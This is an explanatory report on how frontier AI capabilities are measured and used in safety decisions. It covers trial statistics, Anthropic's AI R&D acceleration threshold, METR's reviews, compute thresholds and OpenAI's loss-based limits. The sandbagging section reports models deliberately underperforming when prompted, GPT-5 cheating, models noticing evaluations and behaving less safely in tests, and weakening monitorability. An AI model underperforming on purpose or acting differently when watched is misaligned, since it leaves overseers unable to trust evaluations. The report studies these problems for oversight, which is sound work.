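| 10 | 26% | over 99% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 64% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 18% |

The last column matters most when attempts are cheap, as they were on AISI's hardened practice network. If the model succeeds even once, testers need more trials, 93 in all, to rule out a success rate of 5% or more.

Testers often run a few tasks several times each, but a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, ran each task five times in each condition, and their FrontierMath set had only 12 tasks. If a model failed all 60 runs of such a set, the testers could exclude a 5% success rate only if the runs were independent. If the five runs of a task always gave the same result, the 60 runs would count as only 12 independent trials, and the model might still solve up to 22% of similar tasks. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the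 same task, they would count as 60/(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 20 trials, and the model might still solve up to 14%.

Running a task repeatedly helps testers measure how reliably a model can do it, but they need more tasks to find out how many kinds it can do.

### Leaked questions

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the model's training data, pushes scores up. If a model can answer 40% of questions without having memorized them and has memorized the answers to 30 out of 100, it will score about 58%. The usual sign of contamination is a much lower score on new questions of the same kind, as when Astra went from old browser flaws to new ones. The score may also drop because the new questions are harder.

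As with WMDP, this error usually leads to extra caution rather than a missed danger. A low score on leaked questions is more reassuring than the same score on unseen ones. But contamination can hide a danger when the manager compares two models. Suppose Heron's predecessor scored 58% with leaked answers and would have scored 40% without them. If Heron scores 50% without any leaked answers, it looks weaker than its predecessor even though it is more capable.

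### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also score low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), says the institute found that models could sometimes do this when prompted to. At that point the institute had no evidence of models doing it spontaneously. That finding is a year old, and evaluators can't assume it holds for newer models.

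Evaluators can look for signs of sandbagging in a model's written reasoning. METR used AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, and it also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence that its measurements weren't misleading. But such reviews may become less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let evaluators monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

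A large jump in the score after a little extra training on similar tasks is another warning sign, because it suggests that the model already had most of the ability. Barnett and Thiergart accept that such training might work where people can supply examples of good performance, but they point out that nobody can do so for an ability that humans don't have.

To sandbag only on tests, a model must notice that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) describes its latest research on oversight. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of the runs in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. In an alignment evaluation, which examines how a model chooses to behave, a model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than usual.

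The 96% figure doesn't imply that Mythos 5.2's capability scores are too low. A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. Capability tests also call for the model's best work, which it can give even when it knows it is being tested, as a person can in an exam. But given this finding, evaluators can't assume that such a model is unable to tell tests from real use, so they need separate evidence that it tried.

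Research on how this awareness changes behavior mostly concerns alignment tests. OpenAI acknowledges that awareness has already influenced the results of some of them. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that telling models they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the test's purpose did. All six models in the study behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real use, so awareness doesn't always make a model look better.

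cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5.2 was aware of tests but gave little or no estimate of how this changed its behavior. This is a fair criticism, and a capability report needs the same estimate for its scores. In its August risk report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists the possibility that it has underestimated them among the report's limitations.

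### Can a test set an upper bound?

Barnett and Thiergart are right that no number of failures can prove that a model lacks an ability. They also claim that failing to find an ability isn't even strong evidence of its absence, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation was good enough.

Barnett and Thiergart give a partial reply in their own paper. To judge the risk of misuse, evaluators only need to know what attackers could get out of a model, which may be much less than everything it can do. Evaluators can have advantages that attackers lack, such as access to a version without safety training and the ability to train it further. If a skilled team with these advantages fails, an amateur will probably fail too. Barnett and Thiergart accept this argument in principle, but they thought the evaluations of 2024 fell well short of what it requires. The argument also depends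 on keeping the model's weights secure, so it doesn't work for open-weight models. It is doubtful against states, which may have better experts than the evaluators.

Another reply is that a release decision requires only a probability rather than proof. METR (2026) was uncertain about Mythos 5.2 but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. A manager can use a judgment like this, even though it isn't a firm bound. But METR relied partly on information from Anthropic, and this reliance supports Barnett and Thiergart's view that test results aren't enough on their own.

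A model's failure is more convincing when the task is easy and every route to the harm requires it. *Declare and Justify* (2024), the companion to Barnett and Thiergart's paper, warns that this argument does not hold if some route avoids the task. Experts may know the routes open to human attackers well enough to rule that out. But a model acting alone might find a route that no person would think of, and it might also use abilities that the testers did not bring out.

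Barnett and Thiergart's claim is therefore too strong for a weak model and amateur attackers, where a well-run test can support a practical limit. It is much more persuasive for a highly capable model that might hold back. Even a practical limit needs an expiry date, since GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5% to 100% without any change to the model.

### What a report must disclose

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 against STREAM, a reporting standard. None of the reports gave full details of elicitation or specified what result would have shown its conclusion to be wrong, so readers could not tell whether a low score reflected the model's ability or the way it was tested.

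For a low score to count as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the report should disclose:

- which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were on, and how they counted refusals
- the prompts, tools, scaffold and any extra training, along with how much the latest improvements raised the score
- the token limit, the number of attempts and the feedback, with a curve showing whether the score was still rising
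- the number of different tasks as well as the number of runs, and the highest success rate that the results still allow
- how the testers checked that the tasks were solvable and the answers hadn't leaked
- what evidence they have that the model was trying
- which attackers the conclusion covers, and when someone will repeat the test
- what score would have led the company to the opposite conclusion

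## Deciding when the tests have run out: the case of AI research

Even a well-run test can't rule out a danger once every new model passes it. In 2026 this happened to Anthropic's tests for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, so Anthropic had to use other evidence to decide whether a model had crossed the company's threshold.

### The threshold and how its wording changed

The danger is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which speeds up development further. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessments, version 3.1 of the company's policy covered AI able to do the whole job of a large, first-rate research team, or to "dramatically accelerate" it. The relevant fields were those where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself.

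Testing a model against a whole research team is hard. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it asked instead whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company. If it couldn't, Anthropic reasoned, the model was not close to automating research. METR, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that this missed part of the threat. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results, progress could become much faster even with people still choosing the direction.

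Version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, sets the threshold by the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, paraphrases its two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The speed-up is plausibly attributable to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

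thezvi noticed the same shift in the August risk report, where simple statements had given way to more specific ones. Two experts can agree on what "twice as fast" means more easily than on what it takes to replace a researcher. But the new threshold describes a company over a period of months, so no test of a single model can settle whether the company has crossed it. The first condition also covers progress that Anthropic only expects, which became important in November.

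### Why a doubling

If progress becomes twice as fast, developers have half as long to prepare. In the earlier example, the scores of Heron's successors rose by 2 points a month, so a margin of 10 points gave the developer five months to run a full assessment and install safeguards. At 4 points a month, the same margin lasts two and a half months.

A doubling also implies that AI is helping researchers far more than the number suggests. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, explains why in steps. Capabilities grow through more training computation and through better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. (This corresponds to algorithms supplying between half and two-thirds of the original growth.)

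Researchers' labor is in turn only one input to better algorithms, because testing ideas takes computation. In Cotra's simple model the two inputs matter about equally, so progress on algorithms rises with the square root of labor, and doubling that progress takes four times the labor. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which leads her to a rough figure of ten times the labor for October 2026. She compares this to each researcher living ten days for every day that passes outside, which is much more than having ten colleagues.

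All of these figures depend on the model's assumptions, and the threshold is partly a convention, since nothing changes suddenly between a factor of 1.9 and one of 2.1.

### Task tests and the time horizon

The tests began to saturate before the wording changed. *wunan's Shortform* relays a complaint about the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. According to the complaint, all of Anthropic's tests of AI research were already close to saturation, and the card offered very little other evidence against an imminent acceleration. By the February 2026 risk report, most of the company's tests of autonomous work had saturated. A news story carried by Webull reports that in August Anthropic lowered its confidence in its conclusions because its most concrete task tests were also saturating.

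METR's time horizon should be harder to saturate because it has no maximum score. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR gives models many tasks of known length and fits a curve:

probability of success = σ(β × (log₂ *H* − log₂ *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *H* is the model's time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the S-shaped curve used in the Epoch index. The model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task of length *H*.

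*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, calculates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have since grown about tenfold a year, doubling roughly every three and a half months. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 update added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, but models soon neared the limit again. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a METR estimate of "at least" 16 hours, which is at the upper end of what METR can measure.

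A made-up example shows why the estimate becomes imprecise there. Suppose a model completes 16 of 20 tasks that take people eight hours, and 13 of 20 that take sixteen. Extending the curve through those two points gives a horizon of 28 hours. If the model completes 15 of the sixteen-hour tasks instead of 13, the horizon becomes about 226 hours. A curve fitted to a full suite is more stable, but its estimates are still guesses at lengths for which the suite has few or no tasks.

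Longer tasks would help, but people have to do them first to establish how long they take. One attempt at each of twenty 160-hour tasks would require 3,200 hours of skilled work. If models' time horizons keep growing tenfold a year, extending the suite from 16-hour to 160-hour tasks would keep it useful for only about one more year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in METR's late November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

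### What the staff said

With most of its tests saturated, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five people initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been forecasting something else or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never answered the question directly, but the company counted that person as a no.

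METR's most damaging criticism, in a review published in May 2026, was of the survey's answer options. The lowest one was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Fifteen employees who each thought the chance was 40% could all have picked it. Even a unanimous result could not have shown that the chance was below 4.8%, the chance of danger at which Heron's manager turned on a filter. METR asked for an option such as "<1%", or for respondents to be able to enter any percentage.

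METR also disliked the survey's framing. The title named the safety level at stake, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, which could have pushed the results in one direction, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure. Because of its earlier trials, METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their own work.

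METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the fact that, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of research. METR wrote that without that outside evidence it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. Anthropic had reached a correct conclusion on inadequate evidence, and when it has to decide about its next model, it won't have months of public use to draw on.

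Later surveys asked employees how much AI sped up their work. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that in March 2026, the median estimate among 130 employees was that Mythos Preview raised their output fourfold. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Engineers were contributing eight times as much code as before, but the company said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. In informal emoji polls in October, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast.

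Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* tries to define what the fourfold figure would mean. On one straightforward reading, the company would value having its AI tools as much as having staff who did everything, including meetings, four times as fast without them. The post describes this as very unlikely.

In Cotra's model, a true fourfold speed-up of researchers would make overall progress 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, and a twelvefold speed-up 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The two survey results therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If the employees in October overestimated their speed by a factor of three, Anthropic would still have been below the threshold.

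### How an index became a safety test

The threshold concerns progress itself, but the surveys cover only an input to it. To measure progress, Anthropic uses AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Evaluators plot each model's index value against its date, fit one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divide the later slope by the earlier one.

Nobody has attached an action to any particular value of the index, but version 3.4 attaches one to the ratio of slopes. The ratio is used to measure the pace of overall capability progress, and extra safeguards become due when Anthropic reaches a doubling of that pace. A general benchmark suite has therefore become part of a safety-linked evaluation without any change to its questions.

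The ratio doesn't depend on the index's arbitrary zero or unit, since rescaling the index changes both slopes by the same factor, but it does depend on the distances between scores being right. Lewis's objection that such scales can't measure distances is therefore a serious problem for a slope, though it matters little for a cut-off score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's main estimate from the AECI data was that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Under other assumptions about how difficulty varies among tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

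The measured change in slope also depends on where one line ends and the next begins. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview's index score, found that the second line was 1.86 times as steep as the first with one break point and 4.28 times as steep with another. It adds that Anthropic may optimize more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch AI's.

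The ratio also depends on the baseline. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the recent trend in METR's graph at 29 points a year, so a ratio of 1.9 implies about 15 points a year before. But the policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI made much difference. If Anthropic had once sustained 18 points a year, the ratio would be only 1.6. METR acknowledged that a relatively slow stretch before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it is.

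### Was AI the cause?

Even if progress has doubled, the threshold's second condition still requires AI to be a plausible cause. The index can't show that, because more computing power, more staff, a new training method or a single very large model could also steepen the line.

Some of these explanations imply that the faster pace won't last. *METR Time Horizons* attributes rapid gains partly to companies scaling up reinforcement learning from a low base, and expects slower growth once this training takes up a sizable share of their compute spending. If Mythos Preview did well mainly because it was larger than earlier Claude models, progress would jump once and then return to its earlier pace.

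Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), thinks the public models alone could fit a one-time jump. Several newer models that Anthropic had not released make that explanation much harder to defend, because they continue the steeper line. Including them raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7, in the system card for Anthropic's Haiku model, to about 1.9. dprkay prefers a mixture of a jump and a lasting acceleration, and finds that a jump at the first Mythos model followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the same points quite well. On that reading, the pace of progress has increased but hasn't doubled.

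METR had evidence beyond the graph. According to Brinsa, it confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation. It thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and its subjective estimate was that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

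If the pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the rise, AI alone would have brought it to 1.8. Whether this meets the threshold depends on how one reads "plausibly attributable". On a strict reading, AI has to account for the whole doubling, but Cotra reads the two conditions separately and concluded on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her reading is closer to the purpose of the rule, because a company at 1.8 has nearly the same feedback loop as one at 2.

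### What METR saw inside Anthropic

From mid-August to late October 2026, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal metrics on how it trains them, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

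| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same data with other assumptions about difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| dprkay's jump followed by a new slope | 1.63 after the jump |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty, since it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and not the choice of models or the shape of the scale. The overall judgment has a wider range, which reflects the evidence better, but it covers less than "AI research" suggests. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's restriction to "well specified tasks", which leaves open how much models have improved at deciding what to investigate.

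Readers can check very little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is credible, because a detailed account of how to double the pace of AI research would be useful to anyone trying to do it. Outsiders can debate the index, but it was not what persuaded METR most. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and where they affected its conclusions, whereas in the spring review Anthropic had held a general veto over publication.

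METR is independent in some important ways. Donations fund it, and it takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free access to their models. But it depends on Anthropic's goodwill for the next round of data, and Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time. An assessment that embarrasses the company is therefore stronger evidence than a favorable one. This one was awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the industry in September to slow down.

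On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed the models Anthropic had on July 15, the date covered by the August risk report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it called an early-warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

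In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version that METR read was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below 2, and that the company considered this more likely too high than too low but still found a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the report's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR is right, because the evidence is too uncertain for a shortfall of 0.03 to be meaningful, but the public wording implied that the speedup was definitely below 2.

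### The November determination

In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on November 10 it filed an amendment saying it had done so. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company relied on its "overall rate of progress" and its expectations of future models, not on anything its current models had done.

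In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic judges that the model falls short of the threshold but calls this judgment uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026) responds to the card's treatment of the subject in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, under a heading that begins "We Are Being Gaslit Here". Zinner is more forgiving and points out that both documents can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company expects its research to go.

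They can, because the policy counts expected progress. But it makes little sense to ask whether Mythos 5.2 has met a threshold about the pace of a whole company, because one model can contribute to a doubling that may become visible only in its successors. The system card alone would have reassured a reader, but the next day the company announced the opposite about itself.

Safeguards take months to build, so a company that waits for proof will install them late. Acting on a forecast can avoid this delay, but outsiders can't check a forecast about models they have never seen.

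The determination didn't stop the release of Mythos 5.2, which Zinner describes two days later as Anthropic's newest released model. Reaching the threshold raises the safeguards required but doesn't automatically halt releases. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its current policy on December 2, so the safeguards that apply are those it had planned before the determination. The first visible result was disclosure in a document for prospective shareholders.

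### Counting finished tasks

A developer can also track how often AI agents complete the tasks its researchers give them. Suppose Heron's developer kept such records, and its agents completed 25% of these tasks without help in March and 50% in October.

This measure resists saturation because researchers can give agents harder work as they improve, but that also makes the trend hard to interpret. The doubling from 25% to 50% understates the improvement if staff gave agents more ambitious tasks in October than in March, and overstates it if staff learned which tasks agents do well and stopped handing over the others. Rerunning a fixed sample of old tasks on each new model would separate improvement in the agents from changes in the tasks, until the sample itself saturated.

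Such a count also measures something different from Anthropic's threshold. Even if agents completed half of all research work and people did the rest at their old speed, researchers would work only twice as fast, far short of the tenfold speed-up that Cotra associates with a doubling of progress. This calculation leaves out work that nobody would otherwise have done. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. A count of completed tasks doesn't show whether those extra experiments produce better models.

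The two kinds of measurement would be much more informative together than either alone. The index measures how much faster the models are improving, but it can't be used to identify the cause. Task records don't measure that speedup, but they do record where AI is doing the work. If completed tasks, experiments run and the slope of the index all rose in the same months at several companies, hiring would be a less convincing explanation for the speedup.

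### Deciding without a working test

When a test has saturated, the simplest response is to assume that the threshold has been crossed. Anthropic did this with biological weapons, where it could turn on filters without waiting for a trial. The earlier decision rule supports the same response for AI research. If there is an even chance that progress has doubled, acting is right whenever a miss would be worse than a false alarm, and nobody needs to know whether the true factor is 1.9 or 2.1.

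The difficulty is that some responses burden a developer much more than others. Better protection for model weights and closer monitoring of agents inside the company are worth having even at a factor of 1.5, so a developer loses little by introducing them early. Slowing its own research is a much greater sacrifice, especially if competitors don't slow down, and a developer will want stronger evidence first. The assumption also works only once, because a company that has declared the threshold crossed at a factor of 2 still needs a way to notice when the factor reaches 4.

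Measuring real use can help with that, but some measures are slow to show a change. If progress sped up from 15 to 29 points a year, a model released three months later would score only about 3.5 points above the old trend. Epoch AI's interval for a single leading model in December 2025 was about 7 points wide, so confirming the speedup from the index alone would take several models and probably most of a year. During that year, the company would make what used to be two years of progress. METR therefore recommended in the spring that Anthropic track leading indicators such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs, which can change before the next model is released.

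Outside reviewers can examine evidence that a company won't publish, and METR's assessment changed what outsiders understood because it included unreleased models. But the process was slow. METR's judgment on the July 15 models came out 16 weeks later, and at double speed, 16 weeks brings as much progress as more than seven months at the old pace. Because of the redactions, the public also has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement but not the same as seeing the evidence. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the full report. A government reviewer with legal powers wouldn't depend on the company inviting it back, although it would need METR's expertise and the ability to keep the details secret.

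A developer can combine these responses if it writes them down while its tests still work. For example, it could commit to treating the threshold as crossed once its models complete 80% of the hardest tasks, and to starting the cheaper safeguards that day. It would then have to give an outside reviewer its internal data within a month, and adopt the expensive measures unless the reviewer found that the pace was still well below double. This would put the burden of proof on the developer if it wanted to continue, even though no test could settle the question by then.

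## Using general measures as triggers and shared limits

Anthropic used a general index to judge the pace of its own research. General measures have two other uses in safety decisions. A developer can use one for screening, to show that a model is so far behind the frontier that it doesn't need costly hazard tests. Companies can also agree on a level of general capability that none of them will exceed for now, because nobody can list every danger in advance.

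### Screening out weak models

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template policy for developers whose models are well behind the best. A developer who adopts it can skip the expensive tests as long as three conditions hold:

- The model scores below a general capability threshold, set conservatively below the best models of, for example, early 2024.
- The model scores well below human experts and those same models on cheap tests related to biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research.
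- The developer hasn't specially trained the model on chemical or biological data.

The model has to stay below every score on the list, so an average can't hide a sudden jump on one test. METR leaves the scores blank for the developer to fill in and gives reference results as a guide. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, human experts scored 79% and GPT-4o scored 57.4%, so a cautious developer might set the limit at 45%.

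Heron's manager can use her earlier figures to see why this saves work without adding risk. Suppose experts put another model's probability of danger at 0.2% because it is so weak. Failing the linked test would raise that only to 1.6%, still below the 4.8% at which she turns the filter on.

Once any condition fails, the developer has to run full hazard evaluations. It repeats them whenever a model's effective compute is at least four times that of the last one tested. It also repeats them at least every six months, because better prompts, tools and later training can improve a model without a new large training run. The developer also forecasts how much compute its models would need to cross the thresholds, so it has time to prepare.

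Screening fails when a model's general ability doesn't reflect its hazardous ability. A model trained on genetic sequences might help design a dangerous protein yet score no better than chance on MMLU. That is why the template excludes models with special chemical or biological training, and METR notes that biological design tools may need further tests. The template doesn't exclude models trained heavily on hacking, so the developer would have to rely on the easy-to-run cyber test to identify them.

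Weak elicitation is another problem, because a low score here exempts the developer from further work. Comparisons with the reference models can also be misleading. People have used the models of early 2024 for years without a catastrophe, but mostly with worse tools than those available now. GPT-4 Turbo's improvement on buffer overflows shows that an old model's good record doesn't fully establish that the same model is safe in a new scaffold.

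### Training compute as a trigger

The simplest general measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates compute for the first stage of training as six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens the model reads. A model with 100 billion parameters that reads 17 trillion tokens needs about 10^25 operations. A developer can do this calculation before training starts, when there is no model to test.

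The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Act's recitals describe compute as one reasonable approximation of capability, and note that developers allocate it in advance, so they know early whether they will have to notify the European Commission. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold as algorithms improve. Crossing the threshold therefore determines who has to assess and report risks, but doesn't establish that the model is dangerous.

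California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, which could miss some frontier models. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a detailed Chinese account of his post, attributes this to better algorithms. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single training run, although compute for experiments remains perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

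The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions and that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. If a model takes 10^26 operations to train today, a developer could match it in two years with about 1.1 × 10^25, just above the European threshold of 10^25, and in three years with about 3.7 × 10^24, well below the threshold.

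According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, argues that relying only on the 10^26 FLOPs threshold left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. The recommendation is more credible because of this expected effect on his own company.

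Compute is still a reasonable way to decide which companies must report, since including a harmless model mostly just creates paperwork. It is much weaker as a limit on what models can do. backslashN describes the disclosure as bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train a dangerous model.

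### What pretraining loss measures

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. Pretraining loss is its average error when it does this on text it hasn't seen before. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to compute it:

1. Give the model the beginning of a text and look up the probability it assigned to the token that actually comes next.
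2. Take the negative natural logarithm of that probability.
3. Do the same for every token in the text and average the results.

Suppose a model gives the four tokens in a text probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 10%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 1.15. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, or about 3.2. This means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between roughly three equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of 0.

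Loss also measures compression. Software can store a text in less space by giving shorter codes to tokens the model predicts with higher probability. At a loss of 0.91, each token takes 1.31 bits on average, and at 0.76 it takes 1.10, so the compressed text is about 16% smaller. A model can compress a computer program or a mathematical proof better if it can work out what has to come next, so loss may be evidence of general ability.

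### Pachocki's proposal

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's internal loss figures and proposed using them for safety. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques draw on intelligence that comes from training a good compressor. He expects surprising new abilities to come mainly from better compression, so he wants developers to track compression even when nobody knows what those abilities will be.

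OpenAI measured models' loss on part of its codebase that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. An unreleased model from November had reached 0.732.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70, but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehavior in a model's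 written reasoning. Further limits would follow.

He doesn't set the first limit at 0.70 or any other number, and several OpenAI employees said afterwards that the post wasn't a specific proposal. He also calls for shared norms on how to evaluate models in the new range and how to challenge the safety arguments for them.

Loss has practical advantages for this purpose. It doesn't saturate as easily as a benchmark, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. A developer worried about what the finished model might do can still stop at that point.

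### A sevenfold acceleration, with caveats

OpenAI published losses for 13 of its models, and METR fitted two lines to the data, leaving out the unreleased model. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If loss kept falling at the new pace from the unreleased model's level in mid-November, it would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. At the old pace, it would have taken almost a year and a half to reach 0.70.

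Loss falling seven times as fast doesn't mean that capabilities are improving seven times as fast. METR's range for the acceleration is about 4 to 10 times, 机器之心 reports, and the Epoch index didn't speed up nearly as much. A given drop in loss therefore doesn't always bring the same gain in capability.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarizes a reason METR suggested on December 5 for the gap between loss and the capability index, which is that models differ in how well they use long outputs. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, while the benchmarks in an index let models reason at length. If developers spent 2024 and 2025 teaching models to reason better, the index would have risen steadily while loss barely moved. METR presents this only as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less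 thoroughly than its usual reports.

The shape of the curve may also be partly an artifact of how it was measured. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this. The post expresses doubt, but OpenAI admits that its held-out dataset is small. The dataset is also all code, and newer models train more heavily on code.

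Anthropic's figures offer a partial check, though the company measures loss on different text. Its loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. By November, the company's best internal model had reached 0.225, a rate of decline about twice as fast. The best released model had reached 0.237, which is roughly the old pace. These are rough comparisons between endpoints, and loss had already dropped sharply with Mythos Preview. But they give little reason to assume that every company's loss is falling seven times as fast as before.

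### Comparing one company with another

Companies can't simply agree on a loss of 0.70, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 100-character passage equally well, with a total error of 20. If one divides the passage into 20 tokens and the other into 25, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8, so the second looks more capable.

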